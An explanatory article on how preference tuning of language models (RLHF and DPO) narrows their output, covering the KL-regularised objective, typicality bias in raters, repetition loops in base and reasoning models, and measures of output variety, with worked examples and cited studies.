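# Reward loops and the narrowing of output in preference-tuned language models

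## How language models are tuned on preferences

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It follows a much longer stage in which the model learns to predict text. Developers collect judgements from people or other AI models about which of two answers is better, then adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Much of a chatbot's familiar manner comes from this tuning. Preference tuning also tends to narrow the model's output, so that it often gives much the same answer every time to a question with many acceptable answers. Researchers call this mode collapse when nearly all the probability ends up on one or a few answers.

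### Predicting and sampling text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these, one factor per token:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text, mostly web pages. A model with only this training is called a base model.

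To produce text, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. A setting called temperature, t, controls how likely the less probable tokens are to be drawn. It raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 turns them into roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 turns them into roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. Near zero, the most probable token is almost always drawn. Temperature is applied to each draw after training and does not change the model's weights.

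### From base model to assistant

Given the prompt "Tell me a joke about coffee", a base model may well continue with "Tell me a joke about tea", because a web page could plausibly contain a list of requests. Lambert (2025) describes the same behaviour in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where a base model may follow a question about the capital of France with questions about Germany and Italy.

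Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by training the model to imitate good answers to example prompts, which developers assemble. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only the answer's tokens count in training, and special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. After SFT, the model responds to the coffee prompt with a joke. A model's answer to a prompt is called a completion, and the model is called a policy when it is treated as a probability distribution over completions for each prompt.

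Now the preferences. Developers have the SFT model answer the same prompt twice. Say that the first completion, A, is "Why did the coffee file a police report? It got mugged." The second, B, is "I gave up coffee once. It was a long twenty minutes." A rater reads both and picks A. The pun is a comfortable completion: familiar, agreeable or safe enough to be sure of a decent rating, whether or not it is the best joke available. (Raters also tend to prefer the more predictable of two equally good texts, which goes by the name of typicality bias.)

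According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose approach later models followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT and 33,000 prompts for the comparisons. Tülu 3, an open model released by the Allen Institute for AI two years later, used about a million of each.

### Turning choices into scores

No rater can sit inside a training run and judge every completion, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state into a single number, the reward r. The link between that number and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons:

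P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The formula subtracts the second completion's score from the first's, and the function σ turns the difference into the probability that raters prefer the first completion. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If the pun scores 1.5 and the other joke 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that raters pick the pun 73% of the time. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to the score of every completion for a prompt doesn't change the predictions.

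Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. If the pun scores 1 point higher than the other joke, the loss is 0.31 for a rater who picked the pun and 1.31 for one who picked the other joke, so a choice that contradicts the scores changes them more than one that agrees with them. If 73 of every 100 raters prefer the pun, these changes balance when the gap is about 1.

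The gap between two completions' rewards measures how reliably raters choose one over the other, not how strongly they prefer it. A joke that nearly everyone finds a little better than its rival therefore gets a larger advantage than one that 60% of raters love and 40% can't stand.

### The objective and its exact solution

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF, the reward model then steers the policy. The run starts from the SFT model and keeps a frozen copy of it, the reference policy π_ref, for comparison. The policy π writes completions to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring completions become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Over the whole run the algorithm tries to maximise

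E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt and y is a completion drawn from the policy. The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and β sets its weight. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own completions.

Suppose the reference policy gave the pun a probability of 2% and the policy has since doubled it to 4%. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so with β at 0.1 the penalty on this completion is 0.07, and the pun's reward falls from 1.5 to 1.43. The algorithm compares this with an estimate of the reward the policy usually gets on the prompt. If 1.43 is higher, the update raises the pun's probability again.

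The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from text that the SFT model wrote, and its scores become unreliable on other kinds of text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason and adds that the penalty preserves variety and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. How far it does so depends on β. If the policy in the example collapsed completely and told the pun every time, its KL divergence on that prompt would be log 50, about 3.9. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be 0.39, so an average gain of 0.4 reward points would outweigh it.

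Preference tuning narrows a model's output partly because of the direction of the divergence penalty. The penalty is averaged over text the current policy generates, so it is large for text the reference policy would almost never produce, but completions the policy has stopped generating add nothing to it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the loss is averaged over the example answers, so a model that gives one of them a tiny probability incurs a large loss.

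Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, split the penalty for diverging from the reference policy into two terms. The cross-entropy term discourages text that is improbable under the reference policy, and the entropy term encourages the policy to spread out its probability. In the standard objective a single coefficient, β, weights both terms, so developers cannot use it to increase the spread without also tying the policy more tightly to the reference.

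The objective has an exact solution, and much of the later argument turns on it:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Each completion's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β), a factor that grows exponentially with the completion's reward. Dividing each product by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible completions, makes the probabilities sum to one.

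For any prompt x, dividing the objective by β and rearranging gives log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* maximizes the objective.

For two completions Z(x) cancels, and what remains is a ratio:

π*(A|x)/π*(B|x) = [π_ref(A|x)/π_ref(B|x)] · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose the two coffee jokes start out equally likely, with the same reward gap of 1. The best policy then produces the pun 2.7 times as often as the other joke at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. Slocum and colleagues say β is usually set between 0.01 and 0.1. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Real training runs also stop short of π*, because they use samples, the network has limited capacity, and developers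 end training when performance levels off.

### DPO: the same target without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, DPO, starts from the exact solution and runs it backwards. If every reward function has a best policy, then a policy also implies a reward function. Solving the formula for r gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is hopeless to compute, because it sums over every possible completion. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) drops out. Rafailov and colleagues put what remains into the formula for the raters' choices:

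P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)])

The policy itself now predicts the raters' choices, so developers can train it directly on the pairs. For the coffee prompt, training raises the pun's probability relative to its starting value and lowers the other joke's, with a larger adjustment when the policy's implied ranking of the two is wrong. This method needs no separate scoring and, in its basic form, no sampling during training. The target is the same as before, so at β = 0.1 the ratio of the two jokes' probabilities still has to change by a factor of about 22,000 for the policy to imply a 73% preference for the pun.

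The loss depends only on the gap between the two jokes, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. The probability they lose goes to completions that no rater compared.

By 2026 the standard recipes had grown well beyond the original three steps. Lambert describes leading models as the product of many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and merging several specialist models into one. AI models also now do much of the rating. Most of the popular open datasets for DPO contain a strong model's judgments of other models' outputs.

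### Three cycles

A model's output can feed back into later output in three ways. They are easy to confuse because each can lead a model to repeat itself.

The quickest feedback loop runs through the text already written. Each token the model samples becomes part of the input for the next, so a phrase that has appeared once may be more likely to appear again. A joke told early in a conversation, for example, is still in the input when the user asks for another. The loop doesn't change the model's weights, so its effects don't carry over to a new conversation. It also doesn't involve reward, so it can occur in a base model as well as a tuned one.

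Within a single training run, the policy generates completions, the reward model scores them, and an update to the weights makes some of them more common. The updated policy then generates the next batch. This creates a reward loop, in which completions that become more common appear in more batches and have more chances to be reinforced again. Basic DPO has at most a weaker version of this loop, because its preference pairs stay fixed as the policy changes. Online variants have the full loop because they generate new pairs during training.

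Data also passes from one round of training to the next, or from one model to another. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the repeated procedure. In each round, the latest policy writes new pairs of completions, raters label them, and developers train a new reward model on the labels and then train a policy against that reward model. Developers have to choose whether to use only the newest comparisons or all of them, whether to use the latest reward model or an average of several, and whether to start from the last policy or go back to the SFT model. If the policy in one round mostly tells the pun about coffee getting mugged, most of the coffee jokes that raters see in the next round will be that pun.

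The same route exists without a second round of RLHF. In rejection sampling, the model generates ten to thirty or more completions per prompt, a reward model selects the best, and developers then run ordinary SFT on those. In distillation, a model trains on a stronger model's outputs and can pick up its habits along with its skills. A pattern may remain in the data even after developers have discarded the weights that produced it.

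### Measuring variety

Researchers measure variety by drawing many completions and comparing them, and the result depends heavily on what counts as different.

Lexical measures assess how varied the wording is. A common one divides the number of distinct sequences of one, two or three words by the total number of such sequences. It takes little compute, but it scores twenty rewordings of the mugging pun as varied, and it also scores gibberish highly.

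Semantic measures try to capture differences in meaning. One approach uses an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the average distance between pairs of completions. Another approach uses an AI judge to rate small groups of completions. Slocum and colleagues use both, with 16 completions for each of 500 prompts. They give the judge four completions at a time to rate, from 1 to 5, on how far they agree logically and how much their content differs. They also plot every variety score against measures of quality to avoid mistaking noise for variety.

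A more intuitive figure is the effective number of distinct answers. Completions that amount to the same answer are grouped together, and the effective number is exp(−Σ p log p), the exponential of the entropy, where p is each group's share of the completions. Ten equally common jokes give exactly 10. If 90 of 100 completions are the mugging pun and the other ten are all different, a plain count gives 11 jokes, but the effective number is about 1.7, which is closer to what a user would notice. Another version, 1/Σp², gives rare answers even less weight and comes to 1.2. These figures all depend on the grouping, and a person or a model has to decide whether two puns on "mug" are one joke or two.

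All of these can apply within a prompt or across prompts. Within-prompt variety is the variety among many completions to the same request. Across-prompt variety is the variety among completions to many different requests, with one completion taken from each. The two can differ. A model might have one fixed joke for coffee, another for tea and another for tax returns, which gives it no variety within a prompt but plenty across prompts. Or it might tell a hundred different coffee jokes that all open with "Why did the", and do the same for every other subject. Temperature affects both figures, so comparing two models means little unless their sampling settings match.

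## Repetition in base models, before any reward

A base model can get stuck repeating a sentence. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model with 750 million parameters, trained only to predict Wikipedia text. Given the opening of an encyclopaedia article about a lunar crater, the model wrote one plausible sentence and then repeated that the crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands until the software stopped it. Only about 0.02% of sentences in Wikipedia repeat the one before, so the model was not imitating its training text. Each copy already in the text makes another copy more likely, which Xu and colleagues call the self-reinforcement effect.

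### A sentence repeated by hand

To measure the effect, the researchers took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and pasted each one into the model's input 100 times in a row. They then recorded the probability the model gave to every token in every copy, to see whether, for example, "oranges" is more probable after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone.

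They used three measures. The average token probability for copy n of a sentence with L tokens is

TP(n) = (1/L) × Σ P(token l | n earlier copies, tokens 1 to l − 1 of this copy)

Their second measure is the share of tokens that have a higher probability than they had in the original sentence. The third, the winner rate, counts only those that have also become the model's top choice.

More than 90% of tokens became more probable after a single earlier copy. All three measures kept rising with more copies, then levelled off. They rose even for random strings, so the effect doesn't require grammar or meaning. But they rose faster and higher for real sentences, and among the Wikipedia sentences, they rose furthest for those that were most probable at the start.

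If the software samples tokens, the height of the ceiling strongly affects how long a loop lasts. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.9 of matching the previous copy. The chance of completing another full copy is then about 35%. It rises to 90% at 0.99 per token and to 99% at 0.999, where the loop runs for roughly 100 further copies on average. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a repeated token with a probability of 0.51 continues the loop as surely as one with 0.999, and the loop ends only if another token becomes more probable.

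Xu and colleagues measured how the decoding method affects repetition by giving the model 50 tokens of a Wikipedia article and having it write the next 100. With greedy decoding, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in the output were duplicates. Sampling from the 50 most probable tokens reduced this to 1.6%, and nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (here 90%), reduced it to 1.4%. The rate in the human-written continuations was 1.1%. Xu and colleagues suggest that sampling reduces repetition because it produces less probable sentences, which reinforce themselves less, and because it sometimes picks a token that breaks the pattern.

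Pasting in copies by hand is artificial, and Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, looked for the same effect in text that GPT2-XL generated itself. They counted how often a token came back with a higher probability than at its previous appearance. The count came to 44.1% of the text's length under greedy decoding, 23.7% when sampling from the top five tokens and 17.6% under nucleus sampling. For four-token sequences the figures were 37.8%, 4.8% and 1.7%. Part of that gap arises because sampled text repeats fewer sequences, so fewer can be reinforced. GPT2-XL is small by present standards, and Zhu et al. conjecture that the effect also occurs in larger models.

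Training can remove much of the effect without preference data. Xu and colleagues continued training their model on a mixture of ordinary text and artificially repeated sentences. On the repeated sentences, the loss was lowest when each token had half the probability it had in the previous copy. Under greedy decoding, duplicate four-word sequences fell from 44.2% to 22.0%, and duplicate sentences from 14.5% to 2.9%. The model also became slightly better at predicting ordinary text. So next-token prediction need not produce endless loops, although ordinary training evidently leaves a strong tendency towards them.

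### Copying from the context

None of this explains how a model comes to raise those probabilities. The best-known candidate is a component called an induction head. Language models of the usual design, transformers, contain many attention heads, each of which lets the model draw information from earlier positions in the text when it predicts the next token. An induction head works together with a head in an earlier layer:

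1. The earlier head stores, at each position, a record of which token came just before it.
2. When the model reaches a token it has seen already, such as "love", the induction head searches those records for a position that followed "love".
3. It finds "oranges" there and raises the probability of "oranges" as the next token.

Copying helps a model predict a long article, which repeats names, places and set phrases. But the same copying applies to every token of a repeated sentence, and each new copy gives the model another match to copy from.

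Training text also contains a little repetition, which may be enough to make a model loop. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trained small transformers on walks through a branching diagram, in which a walker heads for a goal and sometimes jumps back to the start. They then replaced one training walk in 1,000 with a walk that only looped. Early in a new walk, the model behaved much as before. Once it had looped for a while, the probability of looping again climbed towards 1, whereas without the looping walks in training it stayed roughly flat. The few web pages that repeat a line hundreds of times could have the same effect on a language model, though the experiment doesn't test that directly.

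Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *LoopGuard* that, in long outputs, some attention heads lock onto a short stretch of recent text once it begins to repeat. In the models they analysed, attention depends on the distance between tokens, not their absolute positions. When text repeats at a fixed interval, the attention pattern at each step is therefore almost the same as one interval earlier, and the model tends to choose the same next token. Models cache results for past tokens, and some software saves memory by deleting the tokens that receive the least attention from the cache. This can make a loop worse, because those are the tokens from before it began. Deleting the repeated stretch instead cut the frequency of loops by more than 90 percentage points on prompts designed to cause them, which is fairly direct evidence that the recent copies sustain the loop.

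### Repetition as a fallback

Copying explains why a loop continues better than why it starts. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) propose that models repeat themselves when they lack the knowledge to continue. They prompted models to complete lists such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". The rings have only five colours, so a model that lists more has to repeat a colour or invent one. Their main set had 95 such prompts, and they marked every answer as correct, invented or repeated.

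Larger models repeated themselves less than smaller ones and invented more answers. On questions about fictitious subjects, which have no correct answer, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion weights to over 30% in larger ones. Pythia-6.9B changed in the same way during training. It mainly repeated itself after its first few billion tokens, and later gave more correct answers and more invented ones. When the prompt named no number, instead of making the impossible request for 25 items, larger Pythia models still repeated fewer answers than smaller ones (an average of 9.7, down from 16.4) and invented more (6.2, up from 2.9). Higher sampling temperatures also led to fewer repetitions and more inventions, but reduced the number of correct answers.

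Within one list, models usually gave correct answers first, then inventions, then repetitions. Ivgi and colleagues take this to mean that repetition is the simplest fallback, used when a model can't produce even a plausible invention. A simpler account could also explain the order. Later items in a list have far more text before them to copy from, so copying becomes more likely down the list whatever the model knows.

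Repetition could come from uncertainty even though models give repeated tokens very high probabilities, because the two findings may concern different moments. When no continuation is good, the first copy could be about as likely as the alternatives, and the copies themselves then raise the probability of the next one. Ivgi and colleagues allow for this when they note that a fallback, once selected, may raise the probabilities of particular tokens. High probability in the middle of a loop is therefore poor evidence about what the model could have predicted before the loop began.

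### Different mechanisms behind the same loop

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested whether all loops work the same way. They gave Pythia base models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and used greedy decoding. The 1.4-billion-parameter model fell into a loop in 82% of cases. For every loop, they built a second prompt containing only two copies of the looping text, which encouraged the model to copy it. The model produced exactly the same words after the natural opening and after the second prompt, so differences in output could not explain any internal differences between the two cases.

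After a natural opening, the model gave the looping tokens high probabilities from the earliest cycles, whereas after the copying prompt these probabilities started low and rose sharply around the second cycle. Two attention heads promoted the loop in both conditions, but after natural openings they peaked about two cycles later, once the text contained enough copies to match. Other heads were active in only one condition. In natural loops, most heads contributed a little to the repetition and none strongly counteracted it. In copied loops, a few heads contributed most of the repetition, and several promoted tokens that would have broken the cycle.

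The copying prompts, which already contained several copies, still produced the same repeated words under loose sampling as under greedy decoding. Natural prompts also kept producing loops under sampling, but the repeated words differed much more from those produced by greedy decoding.

Mahaut and Franzon interpret this to mean that a mechanism spread across the network starts a natural loop, and the usual copying mechanism also contributes once there are repetitions to copy. This is a reasonable interpretation of the timing, but they measured each head's contribution without switching any heads off, so the experiment doesn't establish which heads a loop needs. The two conditions also looked much more alike in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million weights.

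### When a model cannot keep repeating

Many models fail when asked to repeat one word forever, which is surprising if each copy makes the next more likely. After enough copies of "poem", they drift into unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to a mechanism called an attention sink.

The first token of a text normally receives far more attention than its content justifies. This seems to help models write fluently, because it gives attention heads a default target when no other token is useful. In LLaMA-2, the model the researchers examined most closely, the first layer's heads tend to attend to tokens unlike the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, which distinguishes it from later tokens. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this difference and greatly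 enlarge the token's internal values, which attracts attention in later layers.

In a long run of identical tokens, each token attends almost entirely to copies of itself, so the model's first layer treats it as if it were the start of a text. The neurons that normally fire for a first token then fire for the copies too, which turns them into attention sinks and disrupts the output. Yona and colleagues proved that as a run grows, the internal representation of its last token approaches that of the same token on its own. In practice, the effect took about 450 copies to appear in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2 and 4,000 in a version of Llama 3. Holding the responsible neuron at its normal value prevented the failure in LLaMA-2, with little change in performance on standard tests.

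Not every repeated word triggers this effect, and the first-layer details were specific to LLaMA-2. Still, the result shows a limit to self-reinforcement. Xu and colleagues' curves rise to a ceiling across 100 copies of a sentence, but a long enough run of a single token can disrupt the mechanism that was continuing it. In one transcript, LLaMA-1 goes from repeating "poem" to writing a paragraph about the United States in the 19th century, which then starts to repeat.

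### Loops in reasoning models

Endless repetition had become less common in chat models, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and sometimes repeat a passage until they reach the output limit. Pipis and colleagues tested several open reasoning models on problems from a US high-school mathematics contest. They counted an output as a loop if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, looped on 76% of attempts, while the 32-billion-weight version looped on 37%.

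OpenThinker3-1.5B, a student model trained on the outputs of its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for the teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so imperfect learning must account for much of the difference.

Their branching diagram shows how that can happen. At a junction with five paths, the training walks take the correct path 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't tell which path is correct spreads the 70% across all five, giving each 14%. Returning to the start is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, so it becomes the most probable move, and greedy decoding always chooses it. The trained transformer reached the goal in only 5.5% of greedy walks, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a path at random. In a mathematics problem, restating a known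 fact can be the equivalent of returning to the start. Pipis and colleagues found a point where OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how the problem formed its two-letter words, and used sampling to continue from there 50 times each with this student model and its teacher. An AI judge found a useful step towards the solution in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

They also found loops where nothing was hard to learn. When all five paths are equally good, a trained model still slightly favours one or two, and tends to favour the same ones each time it returns to the junction. Greedy decoding always picks the most favoured path, so the model repeats the same wrong turn. Sampling raised success from 44% to about 99%. Raising the temperature helps less when the underlying errors are large. On a version of the harder task, the model still took 67 steps on average at temperature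 1, while a perfect learner would have taken 25.

Does training after the base stage lessen loops or cause them? It depends on the training and on the kind of loop. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built 700 problems that tend to provoke repetition, such as long divisions and Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They counted loops of digits separately from loops of statements. These are the rates for some of their models:

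| Model | Training | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | Base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B-base | Base | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Base | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | Instruction-tuned | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning, from a teacher's outputs | 17.1% | 44.9% |

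Digit loops occur at every stage. Statement loops are rare in the base and instruction-tuned models and much more common in many of the reasoning models. They often begin when the model gets stuck and writes a cluster of sentences starting with "But" or "Wait", and it repeats ideas before it repeats wording. We would expect this from training on long worked solutions, because they restate and backtrack so much that they give a model many easy ways to return to an earlier point.

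Instruction tuning is mostly associated with less repetition. Ivgi and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models repeated fewer answers and invented more than their base versions did, while Pipis and colleagues saw very little looping in some instruction-tuned models whose reasoning relatives looped heavily. This pattern does not hold for every kind of loop, since tuning removed Gemma's statement loops but nearly doubled its digit loops. For reinforcement learning, Pipis and colleagues had only one close comparison. Phi-4-reasoning looped on 43% of attempts, and a version with a small amount of reinforcement learning added looped on 45%. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a reward learned from preferences.

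### Repetition within a text and across samples

A base model's repetition loop does not carry over to a new text. The general tendency to copy is in the weights, but the particular sentence it repeats is only in the input. A preference-tuned model, however, repeats the same joke across separate conversations because training adjusted the weights to make that joke highly likely.

A model can repeat itself within a response without giving the same response across conversations, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose we ask two models for a coffee joke many times, sampling each response in a new conversation. Each time, Model A picks one of 100 equally likely jokes and tells it ten times in a row. Model B always tells the pun about the coffee that got mugged, but only once per response.

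| | Duplicate sentences within an answer | Effective number of jokes across answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 100 |
| Model B | 0% | 1 |

Each joke counts as one sentence here. A measure of repetition within texts would detect a problem only in Model A, while a measure of variety across samples would detect one only in Model B. Mahaut and Franzon observed behavior close to Model A's in their experiment. With mild sampling after natural openings, almost all outputs still looped, but on different words.

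A common fix for loops is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared in the text. It can stop Model A after the first telling, but it doesn't help with Model B because it doesn't take into account the model's answers to other users. Greedy decoding blurs the distinction between the two problems. It always picks the most probable token, so any model gives the same answer to the same prompt, however widely its probabilities are spread. Only sampled outputs can show whether the weights have narrowed.

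None of these eight studies tests whether one kind of repetition causes the other. Tuning that concentrates probability on a few familiar sentences could make loops easier to start, because Xu and colleagues found that sentences with a high initial probability reinforce themselves most. But raters would presumably mark down an answer that repeats itself, so preference tuning could suppress loops while it narrows the choice of answers. An experiment could use Xu and colleagues' training on repeated sentences, which reduces loops without any reward, and check whether the model's answers to the same prompt also become more varied. They measured repetition within each text and how closely the output resembled human writing, but not variety across answers.

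## How a mild preference for familiar text becomes one answer

When several answers are about equally good, raters still have to pick one. If something influences these close choices in the same direction each time, the reward model learns that preference and training amplifies it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that typicality bias, a preference for familiar text, has this effect, and they consider it a fundamental cause of mode collapse.

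The idea comes from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they judge things that come easily to mind to be more likely. Readers judge text to be truer and better written when it is easy to process, and they are less critical of information that fits what they already believe. But these are general findings about people, and familiarity could lower ratings on some tasks. For example, a joke is usually less funny the second time. The hypothesis therefore needs a test on actual ratings.

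### Measuring typicality bias

HelpSteer is a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more typical answer of each pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They measured typicality by the probability a base model gives to the text, since a base model has learned which text is common. Their model of the reward is

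r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how useful the answer is for the task, π_ref is the base model, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. The weight α is the size of the bias, and it is zero if raters don't care about typicality.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the pairs, using the difference in average log-probability per token. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. If one answer's tokens are on average twice as probable as its rival's, an α of 0.57 multiplies its odds of winning by 2^0.57, or about 1.5, so it wins roughly 60% of the time. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

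They looked at four more datasets, most of which have no separate correctness ratings. Using 2,500 pairs from each dataset and five base models, they counted how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would mean no relationship. They were lowest for a dataset of human-rated summaries, between 51.6% and 56.4%. With 2,500 pairs the sampling error is about 2 points either way, so the lowest of these figures could be chance. The rates for the other three datasets were all above 56%. One of them, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgments instead of people's, so AI raters also seem to prefer more probable text.

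### What else could explain the ratings

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality, since one may be clearer, more complete or free of typing errors. A base model assigns garbled text a low probability, and raters reasonably mark it down, which would make α positive even if raters had no preference for familiar text.

Length and flattery are also possible confounds. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that the chosen answers in preference datasets tend to be longer and that raters favour answers that agree with the user. Either tendency could be mistaken for typicality bias. Tokens late in a long answer are usually easier to predict because more text precedes them, which raises the answer's average predictability per token. An answer that repeats the user's opinion is also more predictable because it reuses words from the prompt.

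Training responds to a gap in reward whatever its cause, so if raters prefer probable text because it is clearer, the policy still moves towards probable text. But if α mostly reflects low ratings for garbled answers, it would not separate two well-written jokes, which is the kind of case this theory of mode collapse is meant to explain. A cleaner test would give raters two versions of the same answer, equal in content and length, with one in common wording and the other in unusual wording. Ratings of jokes and stories would also be more relevant than ratings of helpfulness. The association between typicality and ratings is well supported, while the claim that familiarity causes it is plausible but less secure.

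Even if raters were perfectly neutral, the reward might still favour familiar text, because a reward model starts out as a language model and already assigns higher probabilities to some text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favour systematically different values, and traces the differences to the log-probabilities of the underlying base models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from different base models on the same preference data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that a reward model that favours the style of its own base model may inflate a policy's scores whatever the quality of its output, and that a simple correction can't remove the effect because style and content are entangled.

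### How the bias sharpens the distribution

To find the effect of α on the tuned model, Zhang and colleagues put their reward into the exact solution of the RLHF objective:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp([r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)]/β)

The noise term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. The typicality term simplifies because exp((α/β) log π_ref) is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref already in front gives

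π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The derivation assumes that the base model used to measure typicality is also the reference policy in the penalty. In practice the reference policy is usually the SFT model, so the result is an approximation.

If several answers have the same true reward, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their tuned probabilities are proportional to their reference probabilities raised to the power γ. This resembles sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens and training builds it into the weights.

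In this example, the reference policy produces four equally good jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The last column shows the effective number of jokes, as defined earlier.

| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Optimum with γ = 3 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 2.4 |
| Optimum with γ = 11 | 96% | 4% | 0.05% | under 0.001% | 1.2 |

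An α of 0.2 and a β of 0.1 give γ = 3. Raters with that α would choose the most common joke over the rarest one 57% of the time, and over the second most common 51% of the time. Detecting a preference this small would take a large survey. With the same raters and a β of 0.02, γ is 11 and the model almost always tells the same joke.

Sharpening keeps the order of equally good jokes, so the most common joke under the reference policy stays the most common. For the rarest joke to become as common as that one, its true reward has to be higher by (α + β) log 4, which is 0.42 when γ = 3. Unbiased raters would prefer a joke with that advantage 60% of the time. Without typicality bias, an advantage of 0.14 would be enough.

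The measured α of 0.57 can't be put directly into the formula. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. If every answer has L tokens, a weight of α on the average equals a weight of α/L on the sum, so γ is 1 + α/(βL). For 20-token jokes at β = 0.1, γ is about 1.3, whereas using 0.57 without dividing by L would give 6.7. If the answers differ in length, no single exponent describes the effect.

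The effect on particular pairs can still be large. In the HelpSteer pairs with equal correctness, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival has 1.42 times the odds of a higher rating. If a reward model reproduces that gap, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing that answer over its rival by 1.42^10, or about 33.

### Small majorities become near-certainties

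Collapse doesn't require typicality bias. Any steady preference between two answers will do, because the optimum depends exponentially on the reward gap.

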